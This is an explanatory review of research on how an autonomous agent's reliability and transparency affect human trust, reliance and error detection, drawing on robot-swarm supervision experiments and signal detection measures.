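# How reliability and transparency shape trust in autonomous agents and human reliance on them

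## What trust, reliance, reliability and transparency mean

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses actions or recommendations itself, under some degree of human supervision. Researchers often study that supervision with a simple setup in which the agent proposes plans, some of them wrong, and a person accepts or rejects each one. For example, an agent might plan routes for a convoy of supply trucks, with a dispatcher who can reject them. Most of the routes are good, but occasionally the agent proposes one over a bridge that closed overnight, and the dispatcher has to notice in time.

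A person may trust an agent because it has usually been right (reliability-based trust) or because they can see how it reaches its decisions (transparency-based trust). In a 2020 experiment with 32 people and simulated robot swarms, both kinds of trust were associated with more reliance and faster answers. However, reliability-based trust was associated with fewer rejections of bad advice, and transparency-based trust with more.

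Those are correlations in a small sample, and testing them against other evidence requires clear definitions. Reliability is the share of the agent's recommendations that are correct. Transparency is how far the agent shows the person its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. "Trust" is harder to define because in everyday speech it can mean either how the dispatcher feels about the agent or what she does with the route it recommends.

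### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

In the research literature, trust is an attitude. A dispatcher who trusts a routing agent expects it to help her and is willing to depend on it. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's route or letting it send the trucks.

The distinction owes a lot to Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work on the subject cites constantly. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, and even as the state of being at risk. To sort these out, Lee and See borrowed a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust sits at the attitude step and reliance at the end. (Strictly, a willingness to depend is already an intention on this scheme, but the most widely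 used definition of trust includes it, and the gap that matters is the one between either of them and the act.)

Factors other than trust can affect whether people rely on an agent. A dispatcher who trusts the agent may still plan a route by hand because setting the agent up takes longer than the job. Another who doubts it may accept its route because she is too busy to look for a better one. Her confidence in her own map-reading also matters. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models. Trust and reliance do not always increase together, because people also rely on a model to save effort or to find out what it can do. Experimenters therefore need to keep trust and reliance separate. If accepting advice counted as trust, the finding that trusting people rely more would be true by definition.

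Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse, and both pairs of terms are still current. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit from them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a more recent case of overreliance, in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up.

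Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the event an alarm should detect is. Suppose a hazard warning in the trucks catches every real hazard and goes off wrongly on only 2 per cent of safe stretches of road. If 10 stretches in 10,000 are hazardous, the drivers get 10 real warnings and about 200 false ones. They will soon stop listening, although the device is right on about 98 per cent of stretches. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how people will then perform, and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

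Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust can match the agent's average reliability and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the agent gets 95 per cent of its routes right on paved roads and 50 per cent on mountain tracks, and two trips in three are on paved roads. Its overall reliability is then 80 per cent. A dispatcher who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of road has calibrated trust overall but overtrusts it on mountain tracks, where half the routes she accepts will be bad.

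In Lee and See's terms, the dispatcher's trust lacks specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it reflects the capability of each part or mode of a system, and temporal specificity when it reflects changes in capability from moment to moment. Lee and See also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes. If the agent's mountain routes improved from 50 to 90 per cent correct and the dispatcher's expectation rose by only two points, her trust would have poor resolution.

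For correct rejection, the dispatcher has to be able to tell the bad route from the good ones, so that she can turn it down and still accept the others. She can't do that from an overall record of 80 per cent. She could keep a separate record for each kind of road, or the agent could show her information about the route it is proposing.

### Complacency and automation bias

A person can over-rely on an agent by not checking its output, or by checking it and deferring to the agent anyway. Complacency means monitoring the agent less than the risk of its errors warrants. Automation bias means giving the agent's output too much weight in a decision. A dispatcher who never opens the map to check the agent's route is complacent, even if the route is fine. If she opens the map, sees that a bridge on the route is closed and approves the route anyway, she shows automation bias, specifically an error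 of commission. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the agent raised no alarm. These are harder to distinguish from complacency.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

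Some papers, such as *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), equate complacency with over-trusting the system, which makes it an attitude rather than a failure to check. The narrower sense, a failure to check, is more useful for thinking about transparency, because a reason shown on the screen may help a dispatcher who looks at it and is inclined to defer, but it can't help one who never looks.

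### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in an agent: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the agent does and has done, including how often it succeeds and how predictable it is. Process is how the agent works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why designers built the agent and whether people are using it as intended. In trust between people, the rough counterparts are a colleague's ability, integrity and good will.

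A record of reliability is evidence about performance, while transparency is mainly evidence about process. Transparency can also provide information about performance, as when an agent shows the dispatcher a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time. Lee and See point out that people also reason from one basis to another. After two hundred good routes, the dispatcher will probably suppose that the agent's method is sound. If she understands the method, she can estimate how well it will do on a road the agent has never tried. The first inference is less safe because the two hundred routes cover only the conditions in which the agent planned them, whereas knowing that the agent ignores bridge closures would let her anticipate a failure that has not happened yet.

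An operator can learn little about purpose from either kind of evidence. If a fuel company built the route planner to favour roads that pass its own stations, the trucks could still arrive on time, giving the planner a good record. The displayed reasons, fog and distance, could be true but incomplete. The preference would stay hidden unless the designers displayed it or someone studied the mechanism closely enough to infer it. An innocent mismatch can escape notice in the same way, as when a company buys an agent designed for summer roads and runs it all winter. Lee and See observe that trust based on purpose often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what the designer intended. A dispatcher would have to learn that from training or documents, or from knowing who made the agent.

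Lee and See also argue that trust with a single basis is fragile, and that trust based on an agent's motives holds up better than trust based only on its record. This is plausible for machines, since one bad route should reduce a dispatcher's trust more if the dispatcher has only past routes to go on. But the studies they cite in support concern trust between people, including those in close relationships, so applying the claim to machines requires separate evidence.

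### What an agent can show: the SAT model

An agent can show how it works in many ways. Experimenters have most often used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out for the US Army Research Laboratory. Eight of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) had used it. SAT is based on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT levels specify what an agent has to show to support perception, comprehension and projection.

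At level 1 the agent shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The route planner might display, "Taking the convoy to the depot by the north road." The dispatcher knows what is about to happen, but unless she has already heard something bad about the north road, she has little reason to object.

Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account: "North road chosen because of dense fog on the valley road. Trucks have fuel for 90 kilometres." Now she has claims she can check. Perhaps the fog has lifted, or a tanker is waiting halfway and the fuel limit no longer matters. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, describes a similar case, in which operators with access to intelligence reports tell an agent to drop one of its constraints. Without seeing the reasoning,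 they might never have realised that the agent was planning around something unimportant.

Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the predictions: "Expected arrival 14:40, with a 70 per cent chance of arriving before 15:00. Last report on the north bridge is from yesterday." The dispatcher can see from this message that she still needs to check the current state of the bridge.

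Although Endsley's stages of awareness build on one another, a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues allow that someone with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Several of the experiments add the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2 and then with all three. A benefit from adding level 3 could then come from the predictions alone or from having them alongside the reasons. Experimenters also classify the same information differently, with some counting uncertainty as part of level 3 and others adding it as a separate step. An earlier review that van de Merwe and colleagues discuss suggested that such differences in interpretation may explain some of the differences in results.

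A good transparency display should improve calibration, the match between people's trust and the agent's reliability. Someone who learns from the display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and colleagues stated that they did not expect transparency to increase trust. The term "transparency-based trust" can therefore be slightly misleading, since seeing an agent's reasoning may raise or lower trust in it.

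### Display or understanding?

Researchers still disagree about whether transparency is a property of an interface or of the user's understanding. Chen and colleagues define it as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well the interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Wortham and colleagues, quoted by Alonso and de la Puente, define it as how well users actually understand a robot's abilities, intent and constraints. Alonso and de la Puente call transparency a "suitcase-like word", after Marvin Minsky's phrase for words with several meanings. Engineers working on remote control use it in nearly the opposite sense, calling a robot transparent when the operator can work through it as if it were not there. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing-through" and contrast it with "seeing-into", where the agent's workings become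 visible.

This disagreement affects what an experiment can find. If transparency is a feature of the display, an experimenter can turn it on and off and test whether people understand more or decide better. Defining it as the user's understanding would mean measuring it person by person, and would make "transparency improves understanding" true by definition. That is a good reason to treat it as a feature of the display, as van de Merwe and colleagues do. But a display can then count as transparent and raise trust without improving understanding. Suppose the planner gives its level 2 reasons in weather codes that the dispatcher cannot read, and she trusts it more because it looks thorough. There is no reason to think this added trust would help her catch the closed bridge.

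## How good reliance is measured

An agent's recommendation is right or wrong, and the person supervising it accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Experimenters can easily record the overall rate at which people accept an agent's proposals, and they often report it. But this rate covers the whole top row of the table, so it mixes good decisions with bad ones. Suppose a routing agent gets 90 routes in 100 right. One dispatcher studies the map each time and accepts 86 of the good routes and 4 of the bad ones. Another never checks the map and rejects every tenth route to appear diligent, so on average she accepts 81 good routes and 9 bad ones. Both accept 90 per cent of the routes. The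 second dispatcher even seems well calibrated, because her acceptance rate equals the agent's reliability. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls this pattern probability matching.

An experimenter has to count right and wrong recommendations separately to tell the two dispatchers apart. The rate of correct acceptance (CA) is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and the rate of correct rejection (CR) is the share of wrong ones that the person rejects. The dispatcher with the map has a CA of 0.96 and a CR of 0.60, while the other has a CA of 0.90 and a CR of 0.10. Both rates are needed because a person who accepts every recommendation has a CA of 1 and a CR of 0.

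Researchers use the word "hit" in opposite senses. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2023) uses it for a correct acceptance in which participants also had to judge correctly whether the agent's information was accurate. Other researchers use it for catching an error, which is a correct rejection.

### When review improves accuracy

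Let r be the agent's reliability. If turning down a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, as it does when there are only two options, the person and the agent together have

team accuracy = r × CA + (1 − r) × CR

Someone who accepts everything has a CA of 1 and a CR of 0, and scores r. Human review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − r) × CR > r × (1 − CA)

In other words, the reviewer has to catch more wrong recommendations than she throws away right ones.

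If a dispatcher with a CA of 0.95 and a CR of 0.65 reviews 1,000 routes from an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, she catches 65 of the 100 bad routes and rejects 45 of the 900 good ones, so accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, she catches 6 or 7 of the 10 bad routes but rejects about 50 of the 990 good ones. Accuracy then falls from 99 to 94.7 per cent, although her CA and CR have not changed. Her review improves accuracy only when the agent's reliability is below about 93 per cent.

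Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and usually they aren't. At 99 per cent reliability, she rejects about 7.6 good routes for every bad one she catches, so review pays only if accepting a wrong recommendation costs about 7.6 times as much as rejecting a right one. If the alternative to a good route is a ten-minute detour and the alternative to catching a bad one is a convoy stuck at a closed bridge, it easily does. (None of this counts the cost of her time.)

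A reliable agent also makes CR hard to measure, because it produces so few errors. In the first of two experiments on avoiding ship collisions in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), each participant received 32 recommendations to turn, 4 of them wrong, so each participant's CR could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. With an agent that was right 99 per cent of the time, each participant would need about 400 trials to see four errors.

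### Sensitivity and criterion

A dispatcher's CR can rise because she has become better at spotting bad routes, or because she has started rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these. Imagine that each route gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as an odd detour or an old bridge report. Bad routes give more of it on average, but some good routes look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average for good routes and the average for bad ones, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which she rejects. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad routes,

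d′ = z(CR) + z(CA)

c = ½ × [z(CA) − z(CR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28, and proportions below a half give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell good routes from bad ones. A higher c means she needs more evidence before she rejects a route.

Here are three dispatchers, with the accuracy each would reach alongside a poor agent and a fairly good one.

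| Dispatcher | CA | CR | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Team accuracy at r = 0.60 | Team accuracy at r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A and B are almost equally good at telling good routes from bad. B rejects routes less readily, so she accepts more good routes and more bad ones. That makes her less accurate than A with the poor agent and more accurate with the better one. They would be equally accurate with an agent whose reliability was about 74 per cent. C has nearly the same criterion as A but much higher sensitivity, and she is the most accurate of the three with either agent.

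This suggests a hypothesis about the two kinds of trust. A good record should mainly shift the criterion, turning someone like A into someone like B, because she can't tell from an overall record which routes are bad. Useful transparency should raise sensitivity, turning someone like A into someone like C, because it gives her evidence about the particular route.

The division won't be exact. Keeping a separate record for each kind of road would also raise a dispatcher's sensitivity. A dispatcher who trusts the record so much that she stops opening the map both shifts her criterion and loses sensitivity.

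Nor is a shift in the criterion necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and on the stakes. Counting only costs, the dispatcher should reject a route when the evidence she sees is at least this many times as likely on a bad route as on a good one:

[r ÷ (1 − r)] × [cost of rejecting a right recommendation ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one]

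With equal costs, the threshold is 9 at a reliability of 90 per cent and 99 at a reliability of 99 per cent. The dispatcher with a CA of 0.95 and a CR of 0.65 has a sensitivity of about 2.0. With the 99 per cent agent and equal costs, she would do best to catch only about 11 per cent of bad routes while rejecting about one good route in 2,000. Accuracy would then rise from 99 to about 99.05 per cent, which would hardly justify paying her to check the routes. If a bad route cost 99 times as much as a rejected good one, the threshold would drop to 1, and she should catch about 85 per cent of bad routes while rejecting 15 per cent of good ones.

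The same work treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. Calling someone over-reliant is therefore a judgement about her general policy rather than about a single bad route she accepted, and a low CR is not enough to show that she over-relies.

Evidence for the transparency half of the hypothesis is mixed at best. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated sensitivity and criterion from existing experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. Four of their ten datasets included explanations of the AI's advice, across 16 versions and over 50,000 decisions. The explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either measure.

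Displayed reasoning can also move the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models, rather than people, checked restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations came with an account, in varying detail, of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Overall, the models caught over 99 per cent of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent, a problem that a score based only on errors caught would not show. Two of the five models hardly changed. The accounts only asserted that the assistant had checked things and added no evidence, so they may not count as useful transparency.

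### Starting from the person's own answer

People can accept a recommendation without relying on it, because they may have already reached the same answer. To test whether advice changed someone's answer, experimenters can ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Twenty of them used this two-step procedure.

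The simplest measure of reliance is the switch fraction, which is how often people who initially disagree with the advice change their answer to match it. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a dispatcher expects a trip to take 60 minutes, the agent predicts 100 and she settles on 70, she has moved 10 of the 40 minutes, so the weight is 0.25. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

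In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced separate measures for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer when they were initially right and the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets and found relative AI reliance of 34 per cent and relative self-reliance of 80 per cent. Under the formula above, these figures give a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a criterion well towards rejection. People ignored right advice in roughly 14 per cent of all cases and followed wrong advice in about 3 per cent, so underreliance was a much bigger problem than overreliance.

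That may not apply to someone supervising an agent. People who have just committed to an answer have a reason to stick to it, whereas a dispatcher usually sees the agent's route before planning her own. Most participants were also amateurs at the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers.

Studies can use the same name for measures they calculate differently, which can make their figures hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance in the usual way, but their formula divides the number of times people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one by all initial disagreements. Suppose a dispatcher disagrees with the agent 100 times, is right in 20 of those cases, and switches to the agent's wrong answer in 10 of the 20. Her overreliance is 10 per cent by that formula, but 50 per cent if the experimenter divides by the 20 cases in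 which the agent was wrong.

All these measures assume that a recommendation is right or wrong as a whole and that the person decides at a single moment. Neither assumption may hold when a dispatcher drafts a contingency plan with a language model. The plan could combine a good route with a bad fuel estimate, and she might rework it over ten exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph, and recording whether people check the model's sources. They also suggest planting known errors, so that researchers can compare how often people rely on the model with how often it is correct. Where there is no agreed right answer, they would ask whether the person achieved their goal, perhaps weeks later. This measure can mislead, because a sensible plan can turn out badly through bad luck.

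### Trust scores and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust an agent is quick, but their answers generally predict their behaviour only weakly. From published experiments, Patton collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust in an automated system and how often they used it or followed its advice. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the 0.71 came from a study of six people. Stated trust was a somewhat better predictor of how closely people watched the system, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from only two small studies.

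Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, looked at experiments that varied a system's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence on the system. An experimenter who used trust ratings to measure dependence would therefore overestimate how much people's behaviour had changed.

Recent results differ on how closely trust is linked to reliance. Among the 128 students in the two ship experiments, Pharmer and colleagues found correlations of 0.45, 0.59 and 0.67 between trust and following the advice. Even the highest leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The students also rated their trust at the end, after feedback on every trial, so the ratings may partly reflect how the session had gone. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and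 Atchley (2025) found no link in 17 military aviators. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, but they followed more of its prompts when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Studies of conversational AI also suggest that trust is a weak predictor of reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence weakly predicted reliance, and the other dimensions of trust did not predict it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

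*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, describes a three-item trust scale on which scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, but people don't always act as they intend. The review warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement, and this would be true even if scores correlated perfectly with behaviour. A dispatcher who says she trusts an agent completely and then accepts every route it suggests is behaving as her score predicts, but she isn't catching any of its mistakes.

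Questionnaires are still the most direct way to find out why someone trusts an agent. A log of which suggested routes a dispatcher accepted or rejected can look the same whether she trusted the agent for its track record or for its stated reasons, so an experimenter who wants to compare these two kinds of trust has to ask her.

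## The robot-swarm experiments that compared the two bases of trust

A robot swarm is a group of robots that follow simple rules and coordinate without a central controller. Swarms are hard to supervise because no single robot contains the plan. A dispatcher can follow one truck on a map, but someone watching forty drones spread over a valley may not be able to tell whether they are searching it well.

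Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, found that people tended to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance, because they couldn't clearly perceive how well it was doing the task. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust*, by contrast, found that trust depended mainly on performance and reliability, while motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed. In its 20 trials, novices used an automated cloakroom whose robots moved either in a grid or more organically. Performance was the same for both kinds of motion, so the evidence that motion mattered little is more direct than the evidence that performance mattered a lot. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that people need to see outcomes to base trust on reliability, and a cloakroom user finds out whether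 the right coat comes back.

Two experiments by Aya Hussein, Sondoss Elsawah and Hussein Abbass used swarms that gave recommendations, which are easier to judge than movement because each one is right or wrong.

### Does reliability work through trust?

In the first experiment, 32 people supervised a swarm of simulated drones on foraging missions (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*). The drones looked for possible targets, and the swarm used what they had sensed to recommend whether to collect each one. A wrong recommendation could mean collecting something worthless or leaving a real target behind. There were only two options, so the formula for team accuracy in the previous section applies.

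The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and tracked people's trust and responses. When reliability was higher, people accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected fewer of the wrong ones. A greater willingness to accept recommendations in general would produce this pattern, although people may also have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Reliability had no significant effect on response time.

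Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether reliability changes reliance by changing trust. Hussein and colleagues tested this with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some third factor and a part that does not. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Measure the total effect. When reliability rises from 70 to 90 per cent, people accept 12 percentage points more of the recommendations.
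2. Measure the effect on trust. The same change in reliability raises trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale.
3. Measure how reliance varies with trust when reliability stays the same. Each extra point of trust goes with 4 percentage points more acceptance.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3. Trust accounts for 2 × 4 = 8 of the 12 percentage points, and the other 4 come about in some other way.

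The last task is to check whether the 8 points could be due to chance. If trust were only a by-product, reliability would still raise both trust and reliance, but step 3 would give a figure near zero.

Hussein and colleagues analysed the data within subjects, comparing each person with herself at different levels of reliability. Some people rate everything highly and agree with everything, so comparing one person with another would make trust look as if it drove reliance, when both came from an easygoing temperament. The within-subject analysis showed significant mediation, and Hussein and colleagues concluded that trust helps to predict how much people will rely on a swarm and is not "a mere by-product of the interaction".

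Their conclusion about prediction is better supported than a conclusion about causes would be. The researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but not people's trust in it, so step 3 is still a correlation. Reliance could also increase trust, because someone who has stopped checking the swarm's advice may notice fewer of its mistakes.

The total in step 1 can also be misleading. A supervisor who judged every recommendation perfectly would accept 70 per cent of them from a swarm that was right 70 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent from one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Her acceptance rate would rise by 20 points even if her trust never changed, but her rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection would both stay at 100 per cent. The participants' rates of correct acceptance and rejection did change, so something about how they judged the advice had changed.

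Testing whether trust itself changes behaviour requires altering trust without changing the agent. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, describes a 2013 doctoral thesis in which A. S. Clare tried this by giving people favourable or unfavourable information about an automated system for scheduling unmanned vehicles. Clare's model predicted that people with low initial trust would intervene more and perform better. They performed no better overall and made more errors, possibly because intervening so often overloaded them. Lowered trust improved performance only among frequent video-game players. So even where trust affects behaviour, reducing it may not help someone who has no attention to spare.

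### Adding a transparent display

The second experiment, reported in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), compared the two bases of trust. It again had 32 participants, who worked with a swarm at different levels of reliability and transparency. According to the summary in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the swarm was right either 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and people worked with or without transparency. They could also verify a recommendation before accepting it.

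Higher reliability raised trust and led people to correctly accept advice more often, but it also led them to accept more advice without verifying it and more advice that was wrong. Transparency also raised trust, but it helped people use the advice more accurately. Reliability and transparency did not interact on any measure, so there was no sign that transparency helped more with one swarm than with the other.

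Hussein and colleagues found that reliability-based and transparency-based trust were both associated with high reliance and shorter response times. Correct rejection correlated negatively with reliability-based trust but positively with transparency-based trust.

The link between trust and response time need not conflict with the foraging experiment, where reliability had no significant effect on speed. People who are more trusting might answer quickly whatever the swarm's reliability. Trust would then be associated with faster responses even though changing the reliability made little difference.

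The statistical methods included linear mixed models, which suit experiments that measure each person several times. A simple model of this kind for correct rejection would be

correct rejection = baseline + effect of reliability + effect of transparency + interaction + personal offset + noise

The personal offset accounts for some people being more suspicious than others in every condition. The interaction is the difference in transparency's effect between the two levels of reliability. If it is zero, transparency improves correct rejection by the same amount with either swarm.

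### Where the opposite correlations could come from

The paper's abstract and later summaries of the experiment omit how the researchers decided which basis a person's trust had. This is the most important detail for interpreting these correlations. They also omit the trust scale, the exact content of the transparent display and the participants' background.

Researchers could distinguish the two bases of trust by asking people separately how far they trusted the swarm because it was usually right and how far because they could see its reasons. The correlations would then be about differences in attitude, and people who trusted the swarm for its reasons would be the ones who caught more errors. Researchers could instead infer the basis from the experimental conditions, counting a rise in trust as reliability-based if it came with a more reliable swarm and as transparency-based if it came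 with the display. Opposite correlations could then appear even if trust had no effect on anyone's decisions.

Here is an invented example. Team accuracy assumes that the supervisor accepts 95 per cent of right recommendations in every condition.

| Swarm reliability | Transparent display | Trust (out of 10) | Correct rejection rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 4 | 0.50 | 81.5% |
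| 90% | No | 5 | 0.40 | 89.5% |
| 70% | Yes | 5 | 0.60 | 84.5% |
| 90% | Yes | 6 | 0.50 | 90.5% |

Suppose people check a 90 per cent reliable swarm less because its errors are rare, and the display helps them catch errors by giving them evidence about each recommendation. Suppose too that higher reliability and the display both raise trust as a side effect. Higher reliability would then raise trust and lower correct rejection, while the display would raise both. Across all four rows, trust has no correlation with correct rejection. If a designer raised trust in some other way, such as by giving the swarm a friendlier voice, people would catch no more errors than before.

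Catching errors could also lead to greater trust. If the display shows that a recommendation depends on a drone with a faulty sensor, and the supervisor rejects the recommendation, she may trust the swarm more because it let her see the problem.

Some later accounts describe the correlations as effects. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a brain-imaging study of people working with an agent, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) wrote that transparency-based trust "increased" correct rejections and that trust built mainly on reliability increased reliance more than trust built on transparency did. In their abstract, Hussein and colleagues reported a correlation between transparency-based trust and correct rejections. On reliance, they reported only that both kinds of trust went with high reliance.

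With 32 people, the size of any correlation is also very uncertain. If each person contributed one trust score and one correct rejection rate, and the correlation between them was 0.40, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.66. Repeated measurements would give a more precise estimate of each person's behaviour but would not increase the number of people. The foraging experiment supports the finding that higher reliability goes with fewer correct rejections. It had no transparency condition, though, so the only evidence for the positive correlation for transparency-based trust comes from the second experiment.

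Nothing indicates that the participants were experienced drone operators, who might know which parts of a display to check. The stakes may also matter. In their overview of trust models, Hussein and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an agent in risky situations although their trust stayed the same. Trust might therefore predict reliance better in a simulated search than in situations where a wrong decision could kill someone.

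### What a swarm can show

Comparing a display with no display can't show which part of the display was useful. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, including Hussein and Abbass (2021), offer a way to distinguish the parts. They argue that researchers use "transparency" loosely, often as a synonym for interpretability or explainability, and propose treating it as the overarching concept, with interpretability, explainability and predictability under it.

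A swarm is interpretable if a person can make sense of the information it provides, explainable if she can learn why it acted as it did, and predictable if she can foresee what it will do next. A stream of raw sensor readings from forty drones would not make a swarm interpretable, however complete it was. The message "Collect this target: six drones detected metal" helps with explainability because it gives a reason. A map of where the drones will be in five minutes helps with prediction but doesn't explain why they are going there. Explainability and predictability correspond roughly to levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model.

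Hepworth and colleagues think transparency contributes to situation awareness, and through it to effective teamwork between people and swarms. Their architecture is a conceptual proposal built from existing definitions, so it is not evidence that transparency helps people reject bad advice. It does suggest a more useful experiment, in which one group would see the reasons for a recommendation, another would see predictions, and a third would see both.

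Designers also have to decide early what a swarm will be able to show, because adding explanations afterwards is much harder than designing for them from the start. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses swarms in crisis management, attributes much of the problem to sensor fusion, the step that combines many robots' readings into one output. For example, six drones might pass over an object, with four registering a target and two not. If the software keeps only the combined result, "target, 67 per cent", no display can later show the supervisor that the two drones that did not register a target had the clearest view.

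*Crisis Governance at the Joints* also warns of a "transparency fallacy", a term from Edwards and Veale. A dashboard with confidence scores and reasons may meet a formal requirement for explanation but leave operators unable to verify, contest or correct the swarm's classification. A supervisor who has no camera feed and cannot send a drone back for another look cannot test a reason such as "six drones detected metal". The participants in the transparency experiment could verify advice, so their results may not carry over to a system that only displays reasons.

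### Does a reliable swarm need transparency most?

Hussein and colleagues advise that transparency is "a necessary design requirement" when people have to be involved in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. They reason that because high reliability is associated with fewer correct rejections and transparency with more, a transparent display should offset people's tendency to check a reliable swarm less.

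Calling transparency "necessary" is too strong, because the experiment only compared working with and without it. It did not compare transparency with other ways of keeping people alert, such as training them on planted errors or showing them the swarm's record for each type of target.

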